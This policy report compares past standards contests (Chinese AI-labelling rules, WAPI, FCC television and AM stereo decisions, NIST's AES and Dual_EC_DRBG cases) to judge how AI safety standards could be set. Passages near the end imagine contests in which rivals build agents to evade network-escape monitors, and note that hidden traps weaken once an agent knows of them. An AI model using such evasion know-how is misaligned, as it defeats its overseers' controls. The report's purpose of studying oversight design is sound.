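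In August 2023 TC260 published a non-binding guide to labelling AI-generated content. In September 2024 it circulated a draft mandatory standard, and the regulator circulated draft legal measures on the same subject. The government issued the final standard, GB 45438-2025, in February 2025, and four agencies issued the final measures in March. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

The measures establish who has to label content, and the standard specifies how. A visible label on an image must state that AI generated it, in characters whose height is at least 5% of the image's shorter side. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The file also needs a hidden label in its metadata identifying the company that produced it.

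Online platforms have to check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but they detect signs of AI, they mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

Inspectors can check the visible labels with simple measurements. They will have more trouble catching people who crop the visible label out of an image or remove the label in its metadata. The measures forbid malicious removal, but once both labels are gone, the platform has to rely on detection software, which can miss AI content or flag a genuine photograph.

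China was 11 to 15 months ahead of Europe on labelling AI-generated content. The AI Act also requires providers to mark such content, from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Comparing China's labelling rules with the EU's human oversight rules would overstate China's lead. Labelling is also easier to standardise than human oversight, because it doesn't depend on how the person overseeing the system, such as a tired nurse, behaves.

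Recommended standards are not formally mandatory, but they can still carry considerable force. In 2024 TC260 published security requirements for generative AI that later became the basis of a recommended standard. A developer had to keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and could refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Developers have a strong reason to meet these criteria because they need the regulator's clearance before offering many generative AI services to the public.

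These requirements are unusually testable, but the unacceptable answers include ones that violate "core socialist values". By this report's definitions, the requirements are therefore partly an ethics standard, and they can be used for censorship. Moving decisions about rights from private committees to the state doesn't by itself protect anyone's rights.

### WAPI and the limits of a national standard

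China had already tried to impose a national technical standard on foreign companies in a dispute over wireless networks. In May 2003 it issued a mandatory standard containing WAPI, a Chinese method for securing Wi-Fi connections. Wireless products sold in China were supposed to use it from December, with a transition period until June 2004.

China had a reasonable security argument for WAPI, because researchers had already broken WEP, the protection in the existing international standard. But the government had not published WAPI's encryption method and had given it only to selected Chinese companies. A foreign chipmaker would have had to work with one of them, possibly a competitor, and reveal technical details of its own products.

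Chipmakers wanted one format for the world, and switching would have been expensive because they had already invested in the one from IEEE. Intel announced that it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China when the deadline came. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative wrote to Beijing objecting to the rule as a trade barrier. The next month China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

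China then took WAPI to ISO and the IEC, where it competed with 802.11i, IEEE's replacement for WEP. In the ballot that ended in March 2006, the national bodies approved the IEEE method and rejected WAPI. China's representatives accused IEEE of breaking the rules and walked out of a meeting in Prague that June, but the result stood.

The ballot weakened China's position under world trade law, which lets a country's mandatory product rules depart from an international standard only if that standard would not serve a legitimate aim such as national security. In 2003 China could point out that the international standard was insecure, but after 2006 a better one existed, so China would have found it harder to argue that only WAPI was adequate. No trade panel ruled on the question, because China had suspended the requirement before the United States brought a case.

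China kept WAPI in use through softer pressure. From February 2006, government buyers had to give preference to products that supported it, and a few years later regulators began approving Wi-Fi phones that supported both WAPI and the international method. The case shows that a government with a large market can keep a standard in use after losing an international vote.

Trade rules might constrain a government that made its own AI safety standard compulsory less than they constrained China in 2003. For many questions of AI safety and control, there is no international standard that a trading partner could say the government should have used instead. The trade rule in the WAPI dispute also covers only goods, while companies mostly sell access to frontier models as an online service, which falls under a different agreement.

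## What happened when the US communications regulator chose between broadcasting standards?

WAPI stalled partly because chipmakers had already invested in a rival format. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) met similar resistance half a century earlier, when it ruled on colour television. The FCC, which Congress set up in 1934, licenses radio and television stations and decides which frequencies they use. It can also tell them which signal format to transmit, so it sometimes has to act as a referee.

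*AM Stereo and The FCC* (Braun, 1994) describes how the FCC usually chose between broadcasting standards until the 1980s. Companies developed rival formats and tested them under FCC guidance, and the FCC then chose the one that would give the best service to the most people at the least cost. Its decisions on colour television, AM stereo radio and digital television turned out very differently.

### Colour television

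A television set can show a broadcast only if it supports the station's format. *The Following Program* (Dishman, 2013), a history based on court records, reports that the FCC compared the two to a lock and key. In 1947 the FCC said shoppers couldn't choose between colour systems themselves because the frequencies under discussion had room for only one. But it rejected the broadcaster CBS's request to start a colour service because no system was good enough yet.

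Three companies demonstrated colour television systems to the FCC in late 1949 and early 1950. CBS spun a disc of red, blue and green filters in front of the picture tube. The colour changed with each scan, fast enough for the eye to blend the colours. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made television sets and owned the network NBC, changed colour dot by dot. Color Television Inc. changed it line by line. In September 1950 the FCC reported that CBS had the best colour and simple equipment. It found that RCA's colours were inaccurate and its receivers "exceedingly complex", and that Color Television's picture was poor.

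The choice was reasonable on picture quality alone, but Americans already owned 7 to 9 million black-and-white sets, which couldn't show a CBS colour broadcast, even in black and white, without an adapter. The FCC saw the danger and asked manufacturers whether they could build new sets that would receive both signals. If too few agreed, it would adopt the CBS system immediately. One manufacturer told Heinl News Service (1950) that this was "like sticking a gun in our faces". The FCC adopted the CBS standard on 10 October, and a Washington dealer who normally sold 30 to 50 sets a day told Time that he had sold only one.

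RCA sued a week later. It complained, among other things, that the head of the FCC's laboratories had taken part in the case despite having invented an adapter useful with the CBS system. The federal court in Chicago said this affected, at most, how much weight his evidence deserved. According to Broadcasting (1950), a trade magazine, the court also acknowledged that a report to a Senate committee contradicted many of the FCC's findings about RCA, but said it had no authority to consider the report. The court upheld the FCC's order in December but kept it on hold until the Supreme Court could rule.

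The U.S. Supreme Court also upheld the order in *Radio Corp. of America v. United States* (1951), reasoning that courts should not overrule an agency merely because they doubt the wisdom of its decision. It let the FCC refuse to reopen the case, although RCA claimed great progress on a colour signal that existing sets could show in black and white. The Court therefore found that the FCC had acted lawfully, without deciding whether it had chosen well.

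The president of CBS predicted that colour would "sweep the country just as fast as sets can be produced", according to Time's *Radio*. CBS began regular colour broadcasts on five stations on 25 June 1951. By then more than 10.5 million sets could not receive the broadcasts, according to the Early Television Museum, because the lawsuit had given manufacturers time to sell more black-and-white sets.

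The ruling failed because CBS colour was incompatible with black-and-white sets, so stations lost most of their audience when they broadcast in it. Suppose a city has 100,000 black-and-white sets and 500 colour ones. An hour in CBS colour reaches 500 homes, while an hour in black and white can reach nearly all of them. Advertisers pay for the audience, so the station shows little colour, which gives people little reason to buy a colour set. With a compatible signal, the same hour of colour reaches every home, and 500 of them see it in colour. The station can then broadcast in colour without losing viewers, which gives people a reason to buy colour sets.

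Viewers could have broken the circle by paying to adapt their sets. An adapter would cost $15 to $50 and give a coarse picture, and a converter for colour would cost $60 to $150. Even at $15 each, adapting 10.5 million sets would have cost nearly $160 million. The FCC couldn't make manufacturers build in the adapter because, as one manufacturer pointed out in court, it had no power over how sets were made. CBS had planned to stay out of manufacturing but had to buy a company to make its own sets.

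CBS colour never had a full commercial trial. In October 1951, less than four months after the broadcasts began, the government banned the production of colour sets to save materials for the Korean War. The ban hastened the end of the CBS system, but it probably doesn't explain why the system didn't return after the war. In December 1953 the FCC adopted a compatible colour standard from the National Television System Committee, an industry group, and American television used it for decades.

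The FCC had also ended the competition too soon. Broadcasting Telecasting (1951) reported RCA's complaint that the ruling had "immunized" CBS from competition with compatible colour. RCA argued that the FCC could have authorised RCA's compatible system alongside CBS's incompatible one. But some buyers would then have bought a set for the system that lost.

### AM stereo

FM radio stations could broadcast in stereo from 1961, but the FCC saw little need at the time for stereo on AM, the older service. When it opened an inquiry into AM stereo in 1977, Magnavox, Motorola, Belar, Harris and Kahn each offered a system. Existing AM radios could play all five in mono, so AM stereo avoided the incompatibility with existing sets that had ruined CBS colour. But a stereo radio built for one system would not necessarily play another in stereo.

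The FCC never obtained results from a common test of all five systems. An industry group, the National AM Stereophonic Radio Committee (1977), tested only the Magnavox, Motorola and Belar systems and found that all three could transmit stereo. Jeffrey Close, an official at the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, complained in 1981 that the companies' data were not useful because the FCC had not specified which tests it wanted.

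FCC engineers scored the systems in a table. Magnavox got 73 points, Belar 71, Motorola 64, Harris 63 and Kahn 59. Daniel Brenner of the FCC's planning office objected that the numbers looked more concrete than they were. By his account, reworking the table could put Harris first and Magnavox third.

The weight given to each criterion can decide which system wins. In an invented example, system P scores 9 for sound and 5 for coverage, and system Q scores 6 and 7. With equal weights, P wins by 14 to 13. If coverage counts double, Q wins by 20 to 19. The measurements are the same in both cases, so an agency that scores rivals this way has to defend its weights as well as its measurements.

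On 9 April 1980 the commissioners voted four to two to make Magnavox's system the single standard, although the FCC's broadcast staff had recommended leaving the choice to the market. The FCC's chairman, Charles Ferris, asked why they shouldn't hold a lottery if all five systems were acceptable. His question was reasonable, because in a pure coordination game any common format is better than none, but a lottery settles the choice only if the losers accept the result.

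The week after the FCC chose a stereo radio system, engineers at the broadcasters' convention in Las Vegas demanded to know why it had picked one that so many of them disliked. Commissioner James Quello asked an engineer he trusted about the objections and heard that some critics had already spent thousands of dollars on a rival system. Three of the losing companies backed away from promises to support whichever system won. Leonard Kahn, who had invented another losing system, predicted years of lawsuits. In July the FCC asked for more information, and in March 1982 it gave up and left the choice to the market. Commissioner Abbott Washburn dissented, warning that listeners might need several radios to hear all their local stations in stereo.

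The market did narrow the field, but slowly. By January 1988 only Motorola's C-Quam and the Kahn system were left, and 70% of the stations broadcasting in AM stereo used C-Quam, the FCC's chairman told the Los Angeles Times (1988). He still declined to name a standard, because the loser would probably sue. In October 1992 Congress gave the FCC a year to pick one. The FCC adopted C-Quam two days before the deadline, according to the National Association of Broadcasters' *Moment 86*, and sixteen years after the inquiry began.

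By then the FCC was mostly confirming a choice the industry had already made. *Amendment of the Commission's Rules to Establish a Single AM Radio Stereophonic* (1994), which reaffirmed the choice, relied on the industry's convergence on C-Quam and ruled out further testing. C-Quam had come third in the engineers' 1980 table, but its success doesn't prove the engineers wrong, because a format can win through better marketing or an early lead as well as better sound.

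AM stereo never became common, and the delay is only part of the explanation. The FCC's *AM Stereo Broadcasting*, a short official history, says broadcasters and manufacturers held back because neither wanted to invest in a system that might lose. This is convincing for the early 1980s but less so for later years. By 1993 Americans had bought 24 million C-Quam receivers and about nine in ten stereo AM stations used the system, so the risk of backing the loser was small. Yet fewer than 650 stations were broadcasting in AM stereo, and the country had already had nearly 4,000 AM stations in 1961.

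Listeners who wanted stereo could already get it on FM, which had 70% of the radio audience by 1985. A firm ruling in 1980 would have helped AM stereo, but the format would still have arrived 19 years after FM stereo, with sound that was probably no better. Even so, the FCC seems to have taken the episode as a warning, because it later chose a single technology for digital radio (FCC, 2002).

### Digital television

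In 1987 the FCC appointed 25 people from broadcasting, film, cable, electronics and telephone companies to an advisory committee on the next generation of television. The FCC Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service's *Advisory Committee Final Report and Recommendation* (1995) describes how the committee began with 23 proposals and decided early to test only systems that someone had built. Mergers and withdrawals soon cut the list to a handful.

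The main laboratory's broadcasting and electronics sponsors contributed over $15 million, and the companies with systems to test paid another $7.5 million in fees. From mid-1991 to the end of 1992, the laboratories tested each system under simulated broadcast and cable conditions, and ordinary viewers compared the systems' pictures with the same studio-quality reference. The committee had already delayed its schedule by at least two years because General Instrument proposed an all-digital system in 1990 and three of its four remaining high-definition rivals followed. In 1950, by contrast, the FCC had refused to hear about RCA's progress.

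The tests eliminated the one remaining analogue system, from the Japanese broadcaster NHK, but produced no winner among the four digital systems, which all needed more work. In February 1993 the committee offered their makers a choice between another round of expensive tests and combining the best parts of each system.

The even test results made a merger attractive. Suppose the winning design would earn $100 million in royalties and each of four rivals had an equal chance of winning. Another contest would be worth $25 million to each on average, minus the cost of the tests. A quarter share of a joint design would be worth the same $25 million without the cost or the risk. A company that was 80% sure of winning would have refused that deal, but no system was clearly ahead in the tests, so no company had good reason to be that sure.

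In May 1993 seven companies and institutions, including AT&T, Zenith and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, formed the Grand Alliance. The committee's expert groups revised the alliance's design over many months, and the laboratories tested a prototype in 1995. A late rival method of transmitting the signal had to be "demonstrably superior" to earn a test, and it fell short. The committee found the merged system better than any of the original four and recommended it in November 1995.

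The computer industry was still unhappy. The FCC had given computer companies no seats in 1987 because it didn't expect the new television to affect them much. They joined the work later but objected to the proposed standard in 1996, mainly because some of its picture formats used interlaced scanning, which sends only half the lines of a picture at a time. They wanted progressive scanning, which sends every line each time. Some film makers also objected.

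That November, broadcasters, set makers and computer companies agreed to leave the table of picture formats out of the mandatory standard. The FCC adopted the rest on 24 December 1996, nine years after it began work. According to the FCC's *Broadcast Services; Television Broadcast Stations; TV Transmission Standards* (1997), it feared that without a mandatory transmission standard more than one format would survive and everyone would wait to see which won. It could leave picture formats to the market because a set can convert an interlaced picture for a progressive screen, whereas a set that can't decode the transmission shows nothing.

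A small broadcaster complained that the talks behind the compromise had excluded stations like its own, and William Schreiber, who had commented throughout the proceeding, thought the talks might have broken the law on open advisory committees. The standard lasted nonetheless. Stations finished switching to digital in 2009, and the National Association of Broadcasters did not petition for a successor until 2016.

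Like CBS colour, digital television was incompatible with old sets. It survived because the FCC had chosen a "simulcast" system in 1990, which put the new signal on a different channel from the old one. Stations could therefore start digital broadcasts without losing viewers who had not yet bought a new set. Only an agency that controlled the frequencies could have arranged this. The final switch in 2009 still caused an uproar because many people had to buy a converter or a new set.

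### Which conditions would an AI agency have?

| Condition | Colour, 1950 | AM stereo, 1980 | Digital television, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test | Demonstrations of all three systems | None | Same laboratory tests for all |
| Willingness to merge designs | No | No | Yes, once the tests found no winner |
| Ruling in time | Before compatible colour was ready, after millions had bought sets | Withdrawn within two years | Yes, after waiting for digital |
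| Control of a scarce licence | Over stations, not sets | Over stations, not radios | Over stations, with room for a second channel |

An American AI agency could have a common test, at least for some properties of models, since CAISI already runs evaluations with developers' consent. The television committee's rule of testing only working hardware would also suit AI, because an agency could judge a shutdown control by triggering it rather than by reading the developer's policy document. But the television laboratories could produce the conditions they cared about, such as a weak signal, whenever they liked, while an AI safety practice may matter most in an event so rare that no test produces it.

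Developers might also be willing to merge their practices. One company's method of monitoring agents can work alongside another's method of limiting network access, and the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet and establish best practices. But AI developers may save money by agreeing on a weak safety practice, whereas the Grand Alliance of television companies wanted a signal good enough to sell new sets. An agency would therefore have to test the joint proposal itself, as the advisory committee did in 1995.

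Timing would be harder. The RAND study *Compatibility Standards, Competition, and Innovation in the Broadcasting Industry* (Besen and Johnson, 1986) concluded that governments should avoid mandatory standards while the technology is changing rapidly. They thought the case for a mandate was weakest where people use the technology in widely varying ways. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Evaluators were scoring GPT-6 Astra three months after METR published its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a nine-year proceeding would be too slow to be useful.

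An agency could save time by ruling only on the parts of a standard that everyone must share, as the FCC did when it left out the picture formats. This would work for something like the format of an incident report. It is riskier for safety practices, because the clause developers most want to leave out may be the one that protects other people.

An AI agency would not have a scarce licence to grant unless Congress created one. A television station can't broadcast lawfully without a frequency from the FCC, but a developer needs no federal permission to release a frontier model. Without a licence to grant, the agency would have to rely on weaker incentives, such as government contracts or a safe harbour. Even a new licence might leave a gap like the one the FCC faced in 1950, when it controlled television stations but not television sets. A licence that covered only developers would not reach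 people who download a model's published weights and run it themselves.

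## How did the US standards institute settle disputes over encryption and the power grid?

NIST has never had the power to grant licences. Companies are free to ignore its encryption standards, and for many years even federal agencies could waive them. Yet the cipher it chose in 2000 is now used worldwide, and the losing designers accepted the choice. NIST did worse a few years later, when it trusted an intelligence agency's random-number generator. It also did the technical groundwork on the electricity grid for another agency, which then declined to act on it.

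### Why NIST held a contest

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, so that only someone who has the key can read it. From 1977 the federal standard was the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its keys were 56 bits long, so there were about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one after another, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021), a history by the NIST official who ran the project to replace DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so searching for a 128-bit key at the same speed would take about 30 billion billion years.

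The government had already announced one alternative in 1993, a chip containing a secret National Security Agency cipher called SKIPJACK. The chip let officials with a court order recover the user's messages. Outsiders could not examine SKIPJACK, so the government asked five experts to review it. They reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few critics changed their minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the system for recovering messages. The experts seem to have been right about the cipher itself, which cryptographers considered strong for its key length when it became public in 1998, but by then hardly anyone wanted it.

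NIST concluded that outsiders would have to help design and choose the next cipher. On 2 January 1997 it announced the plan and asked for comments on draft criteria. At a workshop in April, participants agreed that 128-bit and 256-bit keys should be mandatory. Critics had suspected since the 1970s that the DES key was too short, and this agreement settled that argument early.

The formal call followed in September. Each entrant had to supply a full specification, working code, an analysis of known attacks and a list of relevant patents, and agree to charge no royalties if it won. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2000) explain in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that security was the most important criterion, followed by cost, including speed and memory, and then qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

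### From 15 ciphers to one

NIST received 21 entries and found 15, from twelve countries, to be complete. At a conference in August 1998 the designers presented their ciphers, and people in the audience proposed attacks on the spot. Members of two rival teams helped break Magenta, the entry from Deutsche Telekom. NIST had a small staff and no money for outside research, but every team had a reason to look for faults in the others' work, and academics could publish whatever they found.

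By March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 candidate ciphers. At a second conference, in Rome, NIST asked attendees which ciphers should advance. Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and one against. Serpent, in fifth place, got 52 votes to 7, and the sixth cipher got 27 to 13. NIST treated the vote as unofficial, but the five finalists it announced that August were the top five in the vote.

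The second round of the competition lasted until May 2000 and drew 136 sets of public comments. Nobody broke any of the finalists, but researchers broke weakened versions, which gave NIST some information. A cipher repeats its scrambling step many times, and each repetition is called a round. If a cipher has 16 rounds and the best known attack defeats nine, the other seven are a safety margin. This margin is a rough guide because nobody knows how many rounds the next attack will defeat.

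NIST considered giving each finalist a numerical score but decided against it because many of the criteria were subjective and people disagreed about the weights. The same problem had undermined the FCC's table of AM stereo systems. NIST instead made an overall judgement and explained it in a report of more than 100 pages. On 2 October 2000 it chose Rijndael, which had "the best combination of security, performance, efficiency, implementation and flexibility", according to Route Fifty's *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard* (2000). The standard came out in November 2001.

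### Why the losers accepted the result

At the last conference, a panel asked a designer of each finalist which cipher they would choose if they couldn't have their own. Rijmen, a designer of Rijndael, chose RC6. The other four chose Rijndael, provided that it had at least 18 rounds instead of its 10 to 14. NIST kept the original number because changing it would have made many of the speed tests obsolete, and people disagreed about how many rounds to add. Ronald Rivest, whose team had entered RC6, still called the adoption of Rijndael "a major milestone in the history of cryptography".

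The losing teams had known the rules before they entered, and they had read the same attacks and comments as NIST. It also helped that the winner was Belgian, which made it hard to accuse NIST of favouritism. Smid recalls a rumour in Europe that NIST would pick IBM's cipher because IBM was American and had worked with NIST on DES.

Money probably mattered as much as fairness. RCA made television sets and had its own colour system to sell, so it fought the FCC's ruling on colour television in court. Rijndael, the cipher that won the contest, earned its designers honour but no royalties, and losing companies could use it in their products for free. Some people wanted NIST to name several winners, or a backup in case someone broke the first. Manufacturers objected that customers would demand all of them, and NIST chose only one.

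NIST reports that its testing programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations of the new standard by 2020, compared with fewer than 700 of DES in about 30 years. Part of the difference must come from growth in the market for computers and phones. A study that NIST sponsored in 2018 estimated the benefits at between 29 and nearly 2,000 times the cost, depending on how far it extrapolated from a survey. The range is too wide for the upper figure to mean much, but even the lowest estimate is a very good return.

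### The generator with a possible trapdoor

A strong cipher is useless if an attacker can guess the key. Computers make keys with random-number generators, and in 2006 NIST published a standard that offered several. The NSA had contributed two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number. At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It outputs most of the digits of the first coordinate of s × Q and takes its next secret number from s × P.

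Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = d × Q. That person could see an output, work out the point s × Q and multiply it by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This gives the generator's next secret number, from which the eavesdropper can calculate every later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Cryptographers call this kind of hidden access a trapdoor or backdoor.

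Researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2005, while the standard was still a draft. In 2006 others showed that the output was slightly biased. NIST could have removed the bias by holding back more bits, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical. If the generator had held back 100 bits, the eavesdropper would have faced about 10³⁰ possibilities. The NSA told NIST that the fix wasn't necessary, and NIST accepted this.

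NIST added a method for users to generate their own points P and Q, but a product seeking NIST's validation had to include the original points, which the NSA had supplied. NIST's staff later explained that they had thought a backdoor unlikely and that the Defense Department was already using the generator. This account comes from *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

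The review began after 2013 news reports, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, claimed that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft revised standard.

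Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who later worked on the White House's 2016 AI consultation, was one of seven experts who assisted the review. He judged it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, since nobody outside the agency has published the number d. Felten thought even the appearance of a possible trapdoor was reason enough to leave the generator out, whether or not one existed. He agreed with a NIST employee that the institute should have considered whether to approve any generator that might contain a trapdoor, instead of trying to judge whether this one did.

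The practical damage is hard to measure. More than 50 validated products included the generator, and some versions of a widely sold encryption library used it by default. But FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that the generator was not in wide use, because experts had long been suspicious of it. The damage to NIST's reputation was clearer, and the institute depends on its reputation because it can't compel private companies to use its standards.

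### What the review changed

In July 2014 the advisers urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, involve outsiders more and hold open contests where appropriate. They also wanted NIST to be able to reject the NSA's advice, though federal law required it to consult the agency. A 1989 agreement had also let either agency take a disagreement to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, after which it might go to the President. NIST couldn't act in the meantime. Felten thought this clause could have worked as a veto, but a 2010 version of the agreement had dropped it.

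NIST (2015) replied that it would publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It put another $6 million into its cryptography work, began revising its agreement with the NSA, created an appeals process, and promised to use contests where experts had not agreed on the best approach.

Publishing the comments seems the most valuable of these changes. It would have let other cryptographers read and answer the NSA's case for leaving the bias alone before NIST published the standard. Appeals would have helped less, because they cover only whether NIST followed its own procedure, not whether the generator it approved was safe.

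### A late break in the next contest

NIST used the contest format again in 2016, when it began looking for encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers, which may one day break many of the methods now in use. It accepted 69 candidates and by June 2021 had narrowed them to seven finalists and eight alternates, according to Smid.

One of the alternates, SIKE, was attractive because its keys were small. In July 2022 NIST chose four other methods and kept SIKE for another round of study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and chose HQC as a backup in March 2025.

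Anyone could run Castryck and Decru's attack, so nobody had to trust them. Open scrutiny removed a bad candidate before it became a standard. Dual_EC_DRBG also had public critics, though, so scrutiny works only if the agency acts on the criticism. An ordinary computer could exploit the flaw Castryck and Decru found, yet nobody had found such a flaw for nearly five years, so surviving a contest is fairly weak evidence of security. Approving methods that rely on different mathematics is a sensible precaution, and this time NIST planned from the start to choose several methods.

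### The power grid: one agency coordinates, another decides

NIST both ran the process and chose the standard in cryptography, but Congress divided those jobs for the electricity grid. A "smart grid" is a network whose meters, substations and control rooms exchange data, which requires common formats when equipment comes from different makers. A 2007 energy act told NIST to coordinate a framework of standards and authorised $5 million a year for this. It directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, to start adopting standards after NIST's work had "led to sufficient consensus in the Commission's judgment" (U.S. Code, 2014).

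In October 2010 NIST told FERC that five families of standards, all from the International Electrotechnical Commission, were ready for regulators to consider (NIST, 2010). FERC held two conferences and asked for written comments. The commenters were "nearly unanimous" that it should not adopt the standards yet, according to the smart grid blogger Richman (2011). They worried about cybersecurity and the unintended effects of adopting individual standards too soon. In July 2011 FERC found "insufficient consensus" and closed the case (*Order on Smart Grid Interoperability Standards*, 2011).

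GoGeomatics' *FERC decides not to mandate NIST smart grid standards* (2011) reported that NIST supported FERC's order and thought a mandate unnecessary because NIST could influence the market by recommending its framework. NEMA (2011), the association of electrical equipment makers, also praised the decision, although some of its members already made products that conformed to standards in NIST's catalogue. A company can build to a standard it thinks is good enough without wanting the government to require it. FERC was looking for consensus on a mandate, which is much harder to get than consensus on a format.

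Separating the jobs let companies share their problems with NIST without handing evidence to a regulator, and a second agency heard the security objections before anything became compulsory. The weak point was that FERC could act only after there was consensus. Companies that merely need a common format can often reach consensus, but then they hardly need a mandate. A mandate may be necessary when each company saves money by skipping a safety measure, but the companies can prevent it by continuing to disagree. A law that set the same condition for AI safety rules would give developers something close to a veto. Congress could instead keep the two jobs separate and set a deadline for the decision, as it did when it gave the FCC a year to settle AM stereo.

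### Could a contest choose AI safety practices?

Cryptographers largely agree that a cipher is broken when someone finds a way to recover the key or the message with much less work than trying every key. AI researchers have no such agreement about safety, and they can disagree even about how to score a single test. An open contest to find the safest frontier model would therefore begin with an argument about what "safest" means.

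A contest for one safety measure is more promising. Suppose NIST invites designs for a monitor that raises an alarm when an AI agent tries to leave its permitted network. Entrants publish their code, and rivals build agents to evade the monitors. Each monitor is allowed one false alarm per 100 harmless tasks. Monitor A catches 95 of 100 forbidden attempts before rivals have read its code, but only 70 afterwards. Monitor B catches 85 before and 80 afterwards. B is the better choice if an agent might learn how its monitor works, and NIST would discover B's advantage only by letting rivals who have read the code attack both monitors.

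But B still misses 20 attempts in 100. A practical attack was enough to eliminate a candidate from the cipher contest, whereas every monitor would probably fail some of the time. A contest could rank the monitors, but someone would still have to decide whether the best one was good enough to rely on.

Publication is also riskier for AI than for encryption. Cipher designers assume that the attacker knows everything except the key, so publishing a good cipher does not weaken it. Some controls on AI agents, such as hidden traps, work less well once the agent has access to their locations. A developer that publishes a frontier model's weights for outsiders to attack also gives the model to everyone, including criminals. NIST could run the contest on models whose weights are already public, but a monitor that works on those might fail on a more capable model.

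For the most capable models, an agency would have to rely on a few evaluators with special access, much as the government relied on five experts for SKIPJACK. The evaluators might be right and still persuade few people. Secrecy inside the government makes it harder to persuade them. The team that ran the cipher contest worried that the NSA might report a classified weakness in a candidate, which would have forced NIST to reject the cipher without saying why. The team found no good solution, but the situation never arose. Under Executive Order 14409, a similar situation is normal, because the NSA's director judges models against a classified benchmark.

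Frontier models also change much faster than ciphers. The cipher that NIST approved in 2001 is the same today, so the attacks that failed against it are still evidence of its security. Test results for an AI model may not hold for the version that replaces it a few months later. The cipher contest took almost five years. An AI contest of that length ending in December 2026 would have started in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's public release, with criteria written for the systems of that time.

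AI developers would also have more to lose than the cipher designers did. If a ruling affected government contracts or protection from lawsuits, a losing company would have good reason to challenge it. NIST could reduce the stakes by requiring entrants to offer their methods royalty-free, as it did with the ciphers. A developer whose monitor lost could then install the winner's, but would still pay to run it.

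## How would a government referee for AI safety work?

NIST's cipher contest picked a winner that everyone could use for free. After a contest over AI safety measures, someone would still have to check which developers use the winning measure and give the others a reason to pay for it. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed giving both jobs to CAISI in a Washington Post piece published on 22 May, *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026). Under his plan, developers whose models match the best safety practice in the industry would get protection from liability under state law.

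### From best practice to safe harbour

Liccardo's referee would compare the products that companies already make, identify the safest, and use those as the standard for the rest, instead of writing safety rules in advance.

CAISI would start by choosing a category of risk. Liccardo mentions cybersecurity, human safety and privacy. Suppose CAISI chose a narrower one, AI agents that break out of the network their operator allows them to use. It would then look for the best practice in the industry, and might find that one developer's mix of strict allowlists and automatic shutdown stops more escapes than any other developer's.

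Next, CAISI would name every frontier model that matches or beats that practice. The developer of a named model would get a safe harbour from state liability, but only for that category. If the same model leaked medical records, its developer could still face a privacy claim. As developers' practices improved, CAISI would raise the standard, so a model that qualified one year might not qualify the next.

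A developer could ignore the plan and release its model, but it would remain exposed to the laws of 50 states. Liccardo expects the plan to start a "race to the top", because AI companies want to beat their rivals and avoid liability. The safe harbour would be the reward that makes testing worthwhile in the second game described earlier.

Companies that use AI would stay under their existing regulators, so a bank would still answer to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Liccardo also wants strong whistleblower protections and barriers against political influence on CAISI.

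He opposes ordinary regulation on the grounds that nobody understands AI models well enough. Developers can't predict everything their models will do, criminals can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and an agent may create dangers of its own. He therefore puts limited trust in model testing. But his own plan has the same weakness, because CAISI would need tests to find the safest models.

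A referee needs less from a test than a regulator does, because a test that overstates every model's safety by the same amount can still rank the models correctly. The ranking goes wrong when the test favours some models over others, perhaps because its software suits one of them. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzles suggest that this could easily happen.

Liccardo also leaves open whether CAISI would judge developers' methods or their models' results. Two developers could use the same method, such as an allowlist, and get very different results. Inspectors can check methods more easily, but if CAISI judged methods, a developer could qualify by copying one that works badly on its own model. Judging results avoids this problem but makes the plan depend more on the tests.

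### Where the bill stands

Liccardo wrote that he was introducing a bill, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no public text or bill number. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, lists him only as a sponsor of a bill on labelling AI-generated content. The tracker is selective, so he may have introduced the referee bill without it being listed there.

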